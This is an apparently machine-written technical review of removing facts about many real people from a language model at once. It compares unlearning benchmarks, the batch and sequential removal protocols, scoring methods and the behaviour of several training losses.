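# Removing many real people from a language model at once

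## What batch removal of real people asks of a model

A large language model learns facts about thousands of real people from its training text and will repeat them to anyone who asks. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch, which costs too much for models of this size. Developers may want to remove copyrighted books or dangerous technical knowledge. They may also want to remove facts about people, because data protection law in some places lets a person demand that an organisation erase what it holds on them. Researchers often test such removals one person at a time, but a provider with many users would have many people to remove, which turns out to be a different problem.

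### One person, and where the person ends

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on 200 famous people, uses the request "forget Stephen King" to show what a model should forget and what it should keep. After the removal, the model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. King is the *target*, the person the model has to forget. The casting of the film is a *neighbour*, a closely linked fact the model has to keep. A *probe* is a test question that checks for either one.

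Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, apply the same kind of rule to Taylor Swift. The answer to each forget question is Swift (who released "Blank Space" in 2014?), and the answer to each neighbour question is somebody else, such as Ed Sheeran. The rule is easy to apply but leaves some cases open. If the model must forget Stephen King, for example, it is unclear whether it should also forget what happens at the Overlook Hotel, which is a fact about his novel. A reasonable person could decide either way, and the choice falls to whoever writes the test.

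This difficulty hardly comes up when the thing to remove is a text. Much of the work on unlearning removes passages, articles or private records, which can be compared directly with the model's output. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) separates such sample-level requests from entity-level ones, which cover everything a model has learned about a person or thing, and rates entity-level requests as significantly more challenging. Some requests fall in between, since a person might want to remove only their contact details or employment history. *FAME* (2025) links entity-level requests to someone who asks for complete removal under privacy law, which the King example also requires.

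Nobody can list every fact about Stephen King stored in a model. The facts came from reviews, film credits, interviews and quiz pages, and Jin and colleagues point out that a single fact may rest on many training documents, which makes it very hard to find them all. The developers of many leading models also do not publish their training data, so there is usually nothing to search. The person making the request could in principle supply the documents, but that would expose the private material a second time. Li and colleagues add that a provider can hardly audit such a submission, which might contain another person's data. In their version of the task, the request is a name, perhaps with a one-line description, and the provider works out what to remove.

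The provider therefore has to build a *forget set*, a collection of texts or questions about the target, and train on that as a stand-in. In *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) used invented authors to measure how much the choice of forget set matters. They first taught a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model exactly 20 question-answer pairs about each author, so they knew everything it had to forget. They then had the model unlearn an author using either the true 20 pairs or 20 pairs that the model itself had produced when prompted about the author. For one strong method, a statistical score of how complete the forgetting was (higher is better) was 0.53 with the true pairs and 0.09 with the model's own. Mixing true pairs into the model-generated set improved most methods. Making the model-generated set longer also improved forgetting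 but reduced general ability.

This may not carry over to real people, for whom there is no true set to compare against. Jin and colleagues found the model's own descriptions of a celebrity more useful as a forget set than passages from Wikipedia. With one method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the two sources gave nearly equal forgetting, but the score on neighbour questions stayed at 79.0 with the model's own text and dropped to 68.1 with Wikipedia's. They suggest this is because the Wikipedia passages contain a lot of irrelevant material. A forget set can therefore fail by including too much unrelated material as well as by covering too little of the person.

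### Fifty people

Some of the work grows in proportion to the number of people removed, as when going from King alone to King and 49 others. *RepSelect* (2026) uses 801 passages to remove ten of the RWKU people, so fifty would need roughly 4,000.

The boundaries, however, can conflict with each other. Suppose Jack Nicholson, who plays Torrance, is also on the list. The model now has to fail the question of who plays Torrance, which it had to answer correctly when King was the only target. Whether a fact counts as a neighbour depends on the whole list, so a set of neighbour questions written for King alone may include some that the model should now fail. All fifty removals also change the same weights, so removing one person may help or hinder the removal of another, an effect called *interference*.

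The usual reason to remove many people at once is the right to erasure, or "right to be forgotten", in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. People can invoke it at any time, but a provider can hardly retrain and release a model for each of them. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, assume that the provider stores requests and processes them in periodic rounds. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, similarly describes a developer that offers unlearning as a public service and then releases an updated model. A single request can also involve a group. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) allows one request to cover a single record, all of a user's records, or all of an organisation's.

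Most people who would use a right to be removed from a language model are not famous. Researchers test removal on celebrities such as Stephen King because nearly every model can answer questions about them, which makes the forgetting measurable.

### Three protocols and the models they leave behind

The original model has weights $\theta_0$. An unlearning procedure $U$ takes a model and one or more targets and returns new weights. There are three ways to apply $U$ to $N$ people.

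In *single-target removal*, each person is removed from a fresh copy of the original model: $\theta_i = U(\theta_0, \{i\})$ for $i = 1, \dots, N$. This produces $N$ models, each with one person removed. Jin and colleagues use this protocol in their main experiment and average scores over 100 people. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still removes one person at a time and averages over ten, and *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) follows it, training separately on 582 prompt-response pairs for each of ten celebrities.

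In *batch removal*, one training run covers everybody: $\theta_B = U(\theta_0, \{1, \dots, N\})$. The resulting single model should have lost all $N$ people. Jin and colleagues ran batches of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. *RepSelect* removes ten people jointly, and *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) removes ten and then twenty. The largest of these batches is in *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026), which lists a forget set of 4,000 biographies covering all 200 RWKU people, also for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

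In *sequential removal*, each step starts from the result of the step before: $\theta_k = U(\theta_{k-1}, \{k\})$. *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version, in which each step may remove a whole set. Like batch removal, the process ends with one model that should have lost everyone, but that model has been updated several times along the way. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) split 20 RWKU people into five requests of four for a 3-billion-parameter model, so each step is a small batch. A later step can restore what an earlier one removed. It can also push an earlier removal further than intended, which damages the rest of the model. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) rates the sequential setting as harder than the batch setting because errors too small to matter in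 one round can accumulate over several. It adds that a provider may need to work in steps even when all the names are known in advance, because it may lack the computing power for the full set.

Published scores for removing one person at a time are easy to mistake for results on batch removal. In Jin and colleagues' single-target experiment, one method lowered the average score on forget questions from 79.6 to 26.2 and the average on neighbour questions from 90.7 to 72.6. These averages come from 100 separately edited models, and the model that lost most of its knowledge of Stephen King was not trained to forget the other 99 people. In a grid with a row for each model and a column for each person, the average forget score covers only the 100 cells on the diagonal, out of 10,000. Batch removal produces a single model, and so a single row, in which every score has to be low.

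The neighbour figure is, if anything, the more misleading of the two. Each copy of the model was edited once, to remove one person, and lost an average of about 18 points on that person's neighbours. If 100 such edits went into the same weights, the losses might largely overlap, add up, or make one another worse, and the single-target average doesn't show which. It is a fair measure of a method only under the easiest conditions, where each copy has to forget one person.

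### The objective

Most methods that retrain the weights, whatever their particular loss function, minimise a weighted sum of two terms. For a batch of $N$ people one can write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{1}{|F_i|}\sum_{(x,y)\in F_i}\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\right] \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(x,y)\in R}\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)$$

where

- $\theta$ stands for the weights of the model, which training adjusts;
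- $F_i$ is the forget set for person $i$, and $|F_i|$ is the number of examples in it;
- $(x,y)$ is one example: a prompt $x$ and the text $y$ that follows it;
- $\ell_f$ is the forget loss, which is low when the model does what the method counts as forgetting, such as giving the true answer a low probability or refusing to answer;
- $R$ is the *retain set*, texts or questions about what the model should still know, and $|R|$ is its size;
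- $\ell_r$ is the retain loss, which is low when the model still handles those examples as it should;
- $\lambda \geq 0$ sets how much the retain loss counts against the forget loss.

When $N = 1$, this is the single-target objective. In sequential removal, each step starts training from the previous model and uses a forget term that covers only the current request. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) allows $\lambda = 0$ when no retain set is available, which leaves only the forget term.

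Splitting the forget term by person is a choice. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) writes the term as one average over the whole forget set, and Belieni and colleagues average over all the examples in a request. The per-person and pooled versions are equal if every person has the same number of examples. If King has 200 passages and somebody else has 20, the pooled version gives King ten times the weight, and the other person may be less thoroughly forgotten.

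Neither version has a separate term for neighbours, so they are included only if someone puts them in $R$. In practice, $R$ often consists of other celebrities. *RepSelect* uses passages about the next ten people in the RWKU ordering, *Unlearning That Lasts* uses text on ten people outside the forget set, and Belieni and colleagues use the questions about the 180 people they never remove. Such data match the forget set in style, but they would protect the model's knowledge of the cast of *The Shining* only by luck or generalisation. Hu and colleagues say that a suitable retain set is often unavailable, and that any retain set biases the model towards its own subject matter.

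### What counts as success

A batch removal must make the model forget every target while preserving its knowledge of all the targets' neighbours and its general ability, meaning its knowledge of unrelated matters, its reasoning and its fluency.

Batch removal requires the model to forget every person, but the objective does not enforce this, because an average over targets can go down while the value for one of them stays the same. A model that has completely forgotten 49 people out of 50 has an average success rate of 98 percent, but if the fiftieth person made a request under a legal right, the provider has still failed to meet it. A batch therefore needs a score for each person, or at least for the worst case.

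Each requirement is also easy to meet if one gives up another. An untouched model keeps all its neighbours and all its general ability, but it forgets nobody. A model can forget everybody through *collapse*, a general breakdown in which it produces repetitive or meaningless text on most prompts. A forget score alone cannot distinguish collapse from successful removal. Belieni and colleagues saw something close to collapse with gradient ascent, a method that trains the model to make the correct answers less likely. After the fourth request, with 16 people removed, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on forget questions had fallen from 0.75 in the original model to 0.03. Its utility score on the people and facts it was supposed to keep had fallen from 0.497 to 0.004.

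## The people, questions and scores in the benchmarks

Whether a removal counts as a success depends on the benchmark's choice of people, questions and scoring method. Much of the evidence on removing many people at once comes from RWKU, WPU and RETURN, three datasets of real people published in 2024. They differ in almost every design choice, so a method's score on one does little to predict its score on another.

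### Famous people and obscure ones

For RWKU, Jin and colleagues started from YouGov's public ranking of the most famous people of all time, matched the names to Wikipedia pages and kept the 200 with the most page views. They then checked that models had memorised text about them. Phi-2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 all reproduced Wikipedia passages about the 200 better than passages from little-read pages or from pages too new to be in the training data.

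Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, chose little-known people instead. Their dataset, WPU (Wikipedia Person Unlearning), has 100 people whose Wikipedia pages draw fewer than 2,000 views a month, such as Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian born in 1819. They left out celebrities and former US presidents because facts about such people appear in a great many documents and involve many other people and things. They judged it impractical to remove all those facts without damaging the model.

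If they are right, RWKU sets a task that no method could fully complete. However, they gave this as a reason for a design choice and did not measure it. *Unlearning That Lasts* reports a related comparison of the probabilities that a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model assigns to correct answers. On 100 questions about four RWKU celebrities, the average log-probability of each piece of the correct answer was −0.52, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.59. On questions about less prominent historical events, such as the Cod Wars, it was −1.78, or about 0.17. The model therefore holds facts about the celebrities more firmly, which fits the worry about removing them, but the comparison involves no unlearning, and the obscure facts are about events rather than people.

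The people in WPU are closer to those who would actually ask for removal, but they still differ from them because they all have Wikipedia pages and the model already knows about them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues kept a person only if the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 could answer at least four questions about them correctly. It probably could not do so for a private individual who appears in a handful of web pages.

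RETURN is the largest of the three, with 2,492 people. *Learning to Refuse* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with a method that trains a model to refuse questions about listed names. The names come from PopQA, an existing set of questions about entities of varying popularity, and GPT-4 wrote 20 questions about each person from the opening of their Wikipedia page. The unlearning experiments use only the 466 people the model knows well, meaning that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answers at least 80 percent of the questions about them correctly. Their pages average about 68,600 views a month, against 36,800 for the rest, so the filter shifts the test back towards famous people.

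### What the model trains on and what it has to answer

RWKU supplies no forget set, so Jin and colleagues have the model write one. They tell the model that it knows the person very well and repeatedly ask it for a short biography. For methods that need false material, they tell the model that it does not know the person at all and ask it to make up a biography. For methods that teach refusal, the model writes questions about the person, and they pair these with answers such as "I'm not sure."

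Text made this way contains the model's mistakes. One sample biography of Stephen King dates *Carrie* to 1973, while the Wikipedia passage on him gives 1974. These mistakes may matter less than they seem to, since the aim is to remove the information stored in the model, including its errors. Facts that are stored in the model but missing from the generated text are a bigger problem, because they never enter the forget set.

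In WPU the forget set is the person's Wikipedia page, which averages about 1,100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The page on Wattenbach also mentions the town of Rantzau, and the model has to forget Wattenbach without forgetting Rantzau. In RETURN the forget set consists of questions. Half of each person's 20 questions are used for training and the other half for the test, so a model can't pass by memorising which questions to refuse.

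The test questions come from GPT-4 in all three datasets. For RWKU, it wrote more than needed from Wikipedia passages, Jin and colleagues kept those that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered correctly, and people checked the remainder by hand. The result is 13,131 forget probes of three kinds:

- 3,268 sentences with a blank, such as "Stephen King was born in ___, Maine";
- 2,879 plain questions, such as which pseudonym King has published under;
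- 6,984 adversarial probes, which try to draw out an answer that the model would otherwise withhold.

The adversarial probes use nine tricks. Some add a request before the question or an encouraging phrase after it, some are in Spanish, French or German, some are multiple choice, and some replace the person's name with a description, such as "the mastermind behind *The Stand*" for Stephen King. Each person has about 66 forget probes on average, more than half of them adversarial.

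GPT-4 wrote the 11,379 neighbour probes about pages linked from the target's Wikipedia page, after the links were filtered for popularity and relevance. The answers should not depend on the target, as with the question of who directed *The Shawshank Redemption*. Some doubtful cases are included as neighbour questions. One is the name of the hotel in the film of *The Shining*, so a model that forgets the Overlook along with King loses points.

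Some probes test knowledge that should survive the removal. Of the seven adversarial examples that Jin and colleagues print for Stephen King, two have William Golding as the answer, because *Lord of the Flies* influenced King. A model that had lost every fact about King and nothing else could still name Golding as the book's author, and the benchmark would count that as a failure to forget. Seven examples are too few to show how common such probes are. If they are at all common, a perfect removal can't reach a forget score of zero, and a method that damages knowledge of other writers gets a better forget score for doing so.

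WPU has far fewer questions about its targets. It has 476 in all, or just under five per person, so one more right answer moves a person's score by around 20 points. This makes WPU poorly suited to judging whether a model has forgotten any particular person. It also has 1,826 questions about entities linked to the targets and 493 about popular people unrelated to them. RETURN has ten test questions per person but no neighbour questions. Its retain set consists of the other well-known people in the dataset, who may have no connection to the targets.

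Because the filters rely on a particular model, a model's scores also need to be compared with its scores before unlearning. Llama 3 initially averages 79.6 on the RWKU forget probes, and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 Mini averages 51.8. A forget score of 25 is therefore a drop of over two thirds for Llama 3 but only about half for Phi-3 Mini.

### How many people go into one run

The size of a dataset is the number of people a tester can choose from. In most papers, the batch removed at once is far smaller.

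| Work | People to choose from | People removed together | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 200 (RWKU) | 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 | Llama 3 (8B) |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | 100 (WPU) | 2, 20 and 100 | Llama 2 (7B) |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | 2,492 (RETURN), of whom 466 well known to the model | about 47 | Llama 3 (8B) |
| *Unlearning That Lasts* | 200 (RWKU) | 10 and 20 | Phi-3 Mini (3.8B) |
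| *RepSelect* | 200 (RWKU) | 10 | Llama 3.1 (8B), Qwen 3.5 (9B), DeepSeek-V2-Lite (15.7B) |

For RETURN, Liu, Zhu and colleagues split the 466 people one to nine between forgetting and retaining, which puts 46 or 47 people in the forget set. Although RETURN has nearly 2,500 names, this batch is smaller than the largest one for WPU, which includes all 100 of its people. For RWKU, the exception is SHRED, by Hu and colleagues, whose forget set covers all 200 people.

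Runs that remove different numbers of people usually differ in other ways too. Jin and colleagues trained for three passes over the data when removing one person and for two when removing a batch, with lower learning rates for the batches to avoid collapse. Liu, Zhang and colleagues went through each person's page ten times in the runs with 2 and 20 people, and twice in the run with 100. In both cases the larger batches got milder training per person, so weaker forgetting in those batches may be partly due to the training schedule. *Unlearning That Lasts* used the same settings for 10 and 20 people, so its comparison is cleaner but covers a much smaller range.

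Other recent papers use RWKU but build their methods around one person. Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, define the task for a set of entities, but they compute the change to the weights from facts about a single one, such as Jackie Chan. They collect facts about him from Wikidata, a public database, reword them as prompts, and keep the most informative ones. They then add a penalty that makes the separate edits point in a common direction. They call the method scalable because it needs only tens of prompts, but that describes how much work one removal takes, not what fifty such edits would do to the same weights. They also examined 100 RWKU people to find out where a model stores facts about them, but did not remove those people as a batch. The two papers on masked diffusion models, which write by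 filling in hidden words in any order, also work with one person at a time.

### Why invented people are an easier test

Much unlearning research doesn't use real people. Its standard benchmark, TOFU (Maini et al., 2024), has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. Testers first teach the model about these authors through fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, and then try to make it forget some of them.

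The advantage is that the tester can train a second copy of the model without data about the authors in question, which shows what perfect forgetting would look like.

This control also changes the difficulty. Ma and colleagues tested both kinds of entity and found that those added by fine-tuning are easier to unlearn than those the model learned in its original training. One plausible reason is that an invented author appears only in 20 question-answer pairs, while a real person appears in many scattered documents. *RepSelect* leaves out benchmarks with inserted knowledge because such knowledge may also be harder to restore by further training, which would make the removal look more durable than it is.

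A method that fails on invented authors will probably fail on real people too, but success on invented authors is weaker evidence that a method will work on real people. That evidence could be weaker still for batches, because twenty real celebrities may well have appeared in the same films, won the same prizes or married each other, while twenty invented authors share few facts with one another or with the rest of what the model knows.

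### Marking the answers

The commonest score in this field counts words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the model's output shares with the reference answer in the same order, allowing gaps. RWKU and WPU use the recall version, which divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference:

$$\text{ROUGE-L recall} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(\text{reference},\ \text{output})}{\text{number of words in the reference}}$$

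where LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence. On forget probes a low score is good.

The measure doesn't account for meaning. *Unlearning That Lasts* illustrates this with the reference "The capital of France is Paris". The answer "The capital of France is Marseille" has five of the six words in order and scores 0.83, while "Paris is the capital of France" is correct but scores 0.5. Judged by these scores, the model that gave the correct answer would appear to have forgotten more.

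The problem is milder for RWKU than this example suggests, because most reference answers are only a word or two long. If the answer is "Portland", recall depends only on whether that word appears. Scoring errors still occur when an answer can be written in several ways. For example, the answer to one RWKU fill-in-the-blank question, on the number of novellas in King's *Different Seasons*, is "four", so a model that writes "4" gets zero, as if it had forgotten.

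Another language model can judge the answers instead. *Unlearning That Lasts* gives Gemini 2.5 Flash the question, the reference and the output, and asks for a yes-or-no verdict. Six people checked 360 of these verdicts and were unanimous on 96.7 percent. Gemini's verdicts agreed closely with theirs, while ROUGE-L scores did not. Switching to a newer Gemini model changed the scores by at most one point. These checks used short factual answers about historical events, so they apply better to birthplaces and pseudonyms than to long free-form answers about a person's life.

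Liu, Zhang and colleagues use ROUGE-L and also have GPT-4 rate from 1 to 3 how well an answer protects the person's information. GPT-4 separately rates how fluent and relevant the answer is, regardless of whether it is true, which helps to distinguish forgetting from collapse. Liu, Zhu and colleagues use a smaller model to classify whether the output agrees with the reference, contradicts it or does neither. They count "neither" as correct, so an evasive answer can be scored as knowledge. *RepSelect* mostly measures how much probability the model gives to the correct answer instead of marking its output.

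All of these scores can mislead if the tester asks each question only once. A model may fail on the wording closest to its training and answer correctly when the same question comes in other words. *Unlearning That Lasts* therefore asks every RWKU question in several wordings, including nine paraphrases written by three other language models. It also repeats the questions with three unrelated question-answer pairs in front, which nudge the model towards answering. The model has forgotten the fact only if it fails every time. The share of questions on which it succeeds at least once is the *worst-case forget accuracy*:

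$$A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\ \max_{1\le j\le m} c_{qj}$$

Here $Q$ is the number of forget questions, $m$ is the number of versions of each, and $c_{qj}$ is 1 if the judge accepts the answer to version $j$ of question $q$ and 0 otherwise.

Asking all the versions of the questions makes a large difference to the scores. After ten RWKU people were removed from Phi-3 Mini with a method that combines gradient ascent on the targets with ordinary training on a retain set, the model got 0 percent of the plain questions right when asked once and 22.1 percent over all the versions. With negative preference optimisation, a gentler method related to gradient ascent, the scores were 24.4 and 50.4 percent.

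Part of this rise has nothing to do with unlearning, because the maximum cannot fall as $m$ grows. The untouched model's score also rose, from 61.1 to 78.6 percent, because it too produces some facts only on a second or third attempt. Dividing by the untouched model's score gives a fairer comparison. By this measure, negative preference optimisation leaves 40 percent of the original knowledge in place on single questions and 64 percent in the worst case, so single questions still overstate forgetting after the correction. RWKU's own adversarial probes do not fix this, since the tester puts each one to the model once and averages the results. They give 35.3 percent for negative preference optimisation.

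Worst-case scoring works only with questions that are hard to guess. Many TOFU questions have a yes-or-no answer, and a model that guessed at random on each of ten wordings would be right at least once in 99.9 percent of cases. Worst-case scoring also makes results from different papers hard to compare unless the papers use the same number of wordings.

### What an average over people hides

Worst-case scoring takes the worst result across the wordings of each question, but it still averages over questions, and so over people. The method proposed in *Unlearning That Lasts* reaches a worst-case forget accuracy of 6.1 percent on the plain questions about ten people. RWKU has about 14 such questions per person, so the model still answers eight or nine of about 140 correctly. The score would be the same whether those questions were spread across most of the ten people or were all about one person.

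A provider with 100 legal requests needs the probability that all 100 people are gone. Suppose that a method completely forgets each person with probability 0.95, independently of the others. On average it forgets 95 of the 100, which would look excellent in a results table. The probability that it forgets all of them is

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006,$$

or about 0.6 percent. With 10 people it would be 60 percent, and with 50 people just under 8. For a 95 percent chance of clearing the whole list of 100, the method would have to succeed on each person with probability 0.9995.

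The same arithmetic applies to the questions about one person. If the model has a 99% chance of failing each of a person's 66 RWKU probes, independently of the others, it fails all of them only about half the time. Whether a person counts as "completely forgotten" therefore depends on how many questions the tester asks and how many right answers the tester allows.

Independence is the weak assumption here. One training run changes one set of weights, so the outcomes for different people are probably correlated to some extent. If they were perfectly correlated, with each run removing either everybody or nobody, the chance of removing everyone on the list would be 95 percent. If every run missed about five people, it would be zero. Both cases are compatible with an average of 95 percent, and distinguishing them requires results for each person over repeated runs.

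## How each training method behaves as the batch grows

The effect of removing many people at once depends largely on the forget loss, which the training objective for a batch does not specify. Each extra person adds training text and therefore more updates to the weights. If the loss keeps changing the weights after the model has forgotten these people, the extra updates damage the model, but if the updates shrink too early, training ends before the model has forgotten them.

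### Losses that push the old text down

Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the current model gives to a text $y$ after a prompt $x$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Gradient ascent minimises the logarithm of this probability:

$$\ell_{\text{GA}}=\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by minimising the log-probability of the text instead of its negative. The log-probability can fall without limit because a probability can always get closer to zero.

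As a result, the gradient for a token that the model should forget is smallest while the model still gives it a high probability and largest once that probability is near zero, so the push never stops. A model computes a score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary and then turns these scores into probabilities. If $p$ is the probability of the token to be forgotten, the derivative of $\log p$ is $1-p$ with respect to that token's logit, and with respect to any other token's logit it is minus that other token's probability. The absolute values add up to $2(1-p)$. If the model gives "Portland" a probability of 0.9 as Stephen King's birthplace, the sum is 0.2. At a probability of 0.5 it is 1, and at one in a million it is almost 2, the maximum.

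Gradient ascent can do more harm as the list of people grows, because it makes more updates. With about 80 passages per person, as in the RWKU text that *RepSelect* uses, and 24 passages per update, as in *Unlearning That Lasts*, two passes over ten people take about 67 updates, and two passes over fifty take about 333. The model still trains on each passage only twice, but biographies share a lot of wording, from "was born in" to plain grammar, and gradient ascent makes all of it less likely. With fifty people, it does this five times as often, and its loss doesn't weaken the later updates.

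This account is inferred from the formula, but the learning-rate tests in *Unlearning That Lasts*, which used ten RWKU people and Phi-3 Mini, fit it. At a learning rate of $3\times10^{-8}$, gradient ascent lowered worst-case forget accuracy on plain questions from 78.6 to 68.7 percent, with no loss of fluency. At $7\times10^{-8}$, accuracy fell to 2.3 percent, but the fluency score, which measures how varied the wording is, fell from 708 to 69. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 2.3 was enough to take the model from retaining most of the facts to collapse. Going from ten people to thirty triples the number of updates, so at a fixed learning rate a growing batch could easily have the same effect.

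*Gradient difference* adds ordinary training on a retain set. With $f$ marking forget examples and $r$ marking retain examples, it minimises

$$\lambda_F\log\pi_\theta(y_f\mid x_f)\;-\;\lambda_R\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x_r).$$

The retain term cannot go below zero, but the forget term still has no lower bound, so neither does their sum. The retain term's gradient opposes the forget term's and grows as the retain text becomes less likely. This can keep the model working on text that resembles the retain set, but the objective still sets no level at which forgetting is sufficient.

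Negative preference optimisation (NPO) does have such a point. It compares the current model with the original one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta>0$ controls how quickly the loss levels off. Let $r$ be the ratio of the two probabilities. Differentiating gives the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by

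$$w=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}.$$

At the start, $r=1$ and $w=1$, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. As the text becomes less likely, $w$ goes to zero, and so does the push to make the text even less likely.

The push can weaken too soon because $r$ is computed over the whole text. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the model still gives each token of a 200-token biography 90 percent of its original probability. Then $r=0.9^{200}\approx7\times10^{-10}$ and $w\approx0.22$, so the push has already lost almost four fifths of its strength. For a three-token answer, the same drop per token would leave $w$ at 0.98. A variant, SimNPO, removes this effect by dividing the log-probability by the length of the text and dropping the comparison with the original model.

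*Unlearning That Lasts* instead attributes NPO's need for careful tuning to its loss having no upper limit. That seems less convincing, because $r$ starts at 1 and falls during training, away from the region where the loss is large, and $w$ can't exceed 2 anyway.

### Losses that supply something to say instead

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of texts, which in RWKU are the model's own biography of the person and a made-up one. Let $r_l$ be the ratio of current to original probability for the model's own biography, and $r_w$ the same ratio for the made-up one. The loss is

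$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{r_w}{r_l}\right)$$

Each update makes the made-up text more likely and the real text less likely, with a strength of $\beta\, r_l^{\beta}/(r_w^{\beta}+r_l^{\beta})$. The strength starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the gap between the two texts widens. The loss depends only on this gap, so it can fall a long way when the made-up text becomes more likely, even if the real biography stays almost as likely as before.

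DPO also trains the model to make things up. When Jin and colleagues removed one person at a time from Llama 3, DPO cut the average score on general trivia from 53.5 to 25.8. Gradient ascent lowered it to 52.5 and NPO to 41.2.

*Refusal tuning* is ordinary training on questions about the person, with an answer such as "I'm not sure" in place of the true one:

$$\ell_{\text{RT}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)$$

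The loss reaches its minimum of zero when the model is certain to refuse. For a refusal token with probability $q$, the gradients add up to $2(1-q)$, so they are largest at the start of training and shrink as the model learns to refuse.

The weakness of refusal tuning is that its loss doesn't include the true answer. Training the model to refuse a question makes the fact less likely as a reply to that question, but another kind of prompt may still bring it out. In the single-target runs on Llama 3, Jin and colleagues found that refusal tuning lowered the score on plain questions from 76.4 to 13.4, but lowered the score on fill-in-the-blank sentences only from 85.9 to 72.7. After one such run, the model still completed a sentence about the birthplace of the American businessman Mark Cuban with "Pittsburgh".

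JensUn, the method that *Unlearning That Lasts* introduces, also trains towards a refusal. It repeats the words "No idea" until they are as long as the original text, then uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far the model's output is from them. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ with midpoint $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$,

$$\text{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),$$

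where $D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\log(P_i/Q_i)$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The forget loss for each token lies between 0 and $\log 2$. The retain loss is the same divergence, taken between the current model and the original one on retain text.

### The gradient at a refusal probability of 0.001

The case for this loss rests on a lemma about a single token. Let the target put all its probability on one refusal token, and let $q$ be the probability that the model gives it. The KL divergence from target to model is then $-\log q$, which is exactly the refusal-tuning loss, so the lemma compares JensUn's forget loss with refusal tuning. Adding up the absolute derivatives over all logits gives

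$$\|\nabla D_{\text{KL}}\|_1=2(1-q),\qquad \|\nabla\,\text{JSD}\|_1=q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}.$$

In both cases, half the total comes from the logit of the refusal token and half from all the other logits combined. The extra factor of $q$ in the second formula makes the gradient much smaller, because an ordinary model almost never starts an answer about Stephen King with "No", so $q$ is tiny. At $q=0.001$, the KL gradient is $2\times0.999=1.998$, while the Jensen-Shannon gradient is $0.001\times0.999\times\log 1001\approx0.0069$, about 290 times smaller.

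| Probability of the refusal token | KL gradient | Jensen-Shannon gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.998 | 0.0069 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.216 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.275 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.067 |

The KL push starts near its maximum and declines. The Jensen-Shannon push starts near zero, peaks at about 0.31 when the refusal has a probability of about a third, and then declines.

A forget gradient that starts as small as 0.0069 does little to shrink the steps, because AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, divides each update by the average size of past gradients. The retain loss has no effect on the first step, since its gradient is exactly zero under both divergences until the model has changed. The advantage of a small forget gradient must therefore come immediately afterwards, when a small retain gradient appears. This retain gradient can influence the update when the forget gradient is 0.007,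 but hardly when it is 2.

Training curves on the questions about historical events show roughly this pattern. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 lost all the forget answers within about 100 steps. Its retain loss rose at first, but its accuracy on the retain questions was back at the original level by about step 175. A version of JensUn with KL divergence in both terms forgot nearly as well, with a worst-case accuracy of 1 percent against JensUn's 0. But its replies to general requests had a win rate of only 0.36 against the original model's, compared with 0.48 for JensUn. A judge model scored the replies, and 0.5 means equal quality. *Unlearning That Lasts* has no KL run on the RWKU people, so the lemma's main experimental support comes from the questions about events.

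### From ten people to fifty

Jin and colleagues tested gradient ascent, NPO, DPO and refusal tuning on batches of 10 to 50 people, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They reported the results as curves, without a table of values. Gradient ascent began to collapse at 30 people. DPO and NPO did not fully remove the people, and scores on both forget and neighbour probes stayed close to their starting values. Refusal tuning was the steadiest and removed the people without much effect on neighbours.

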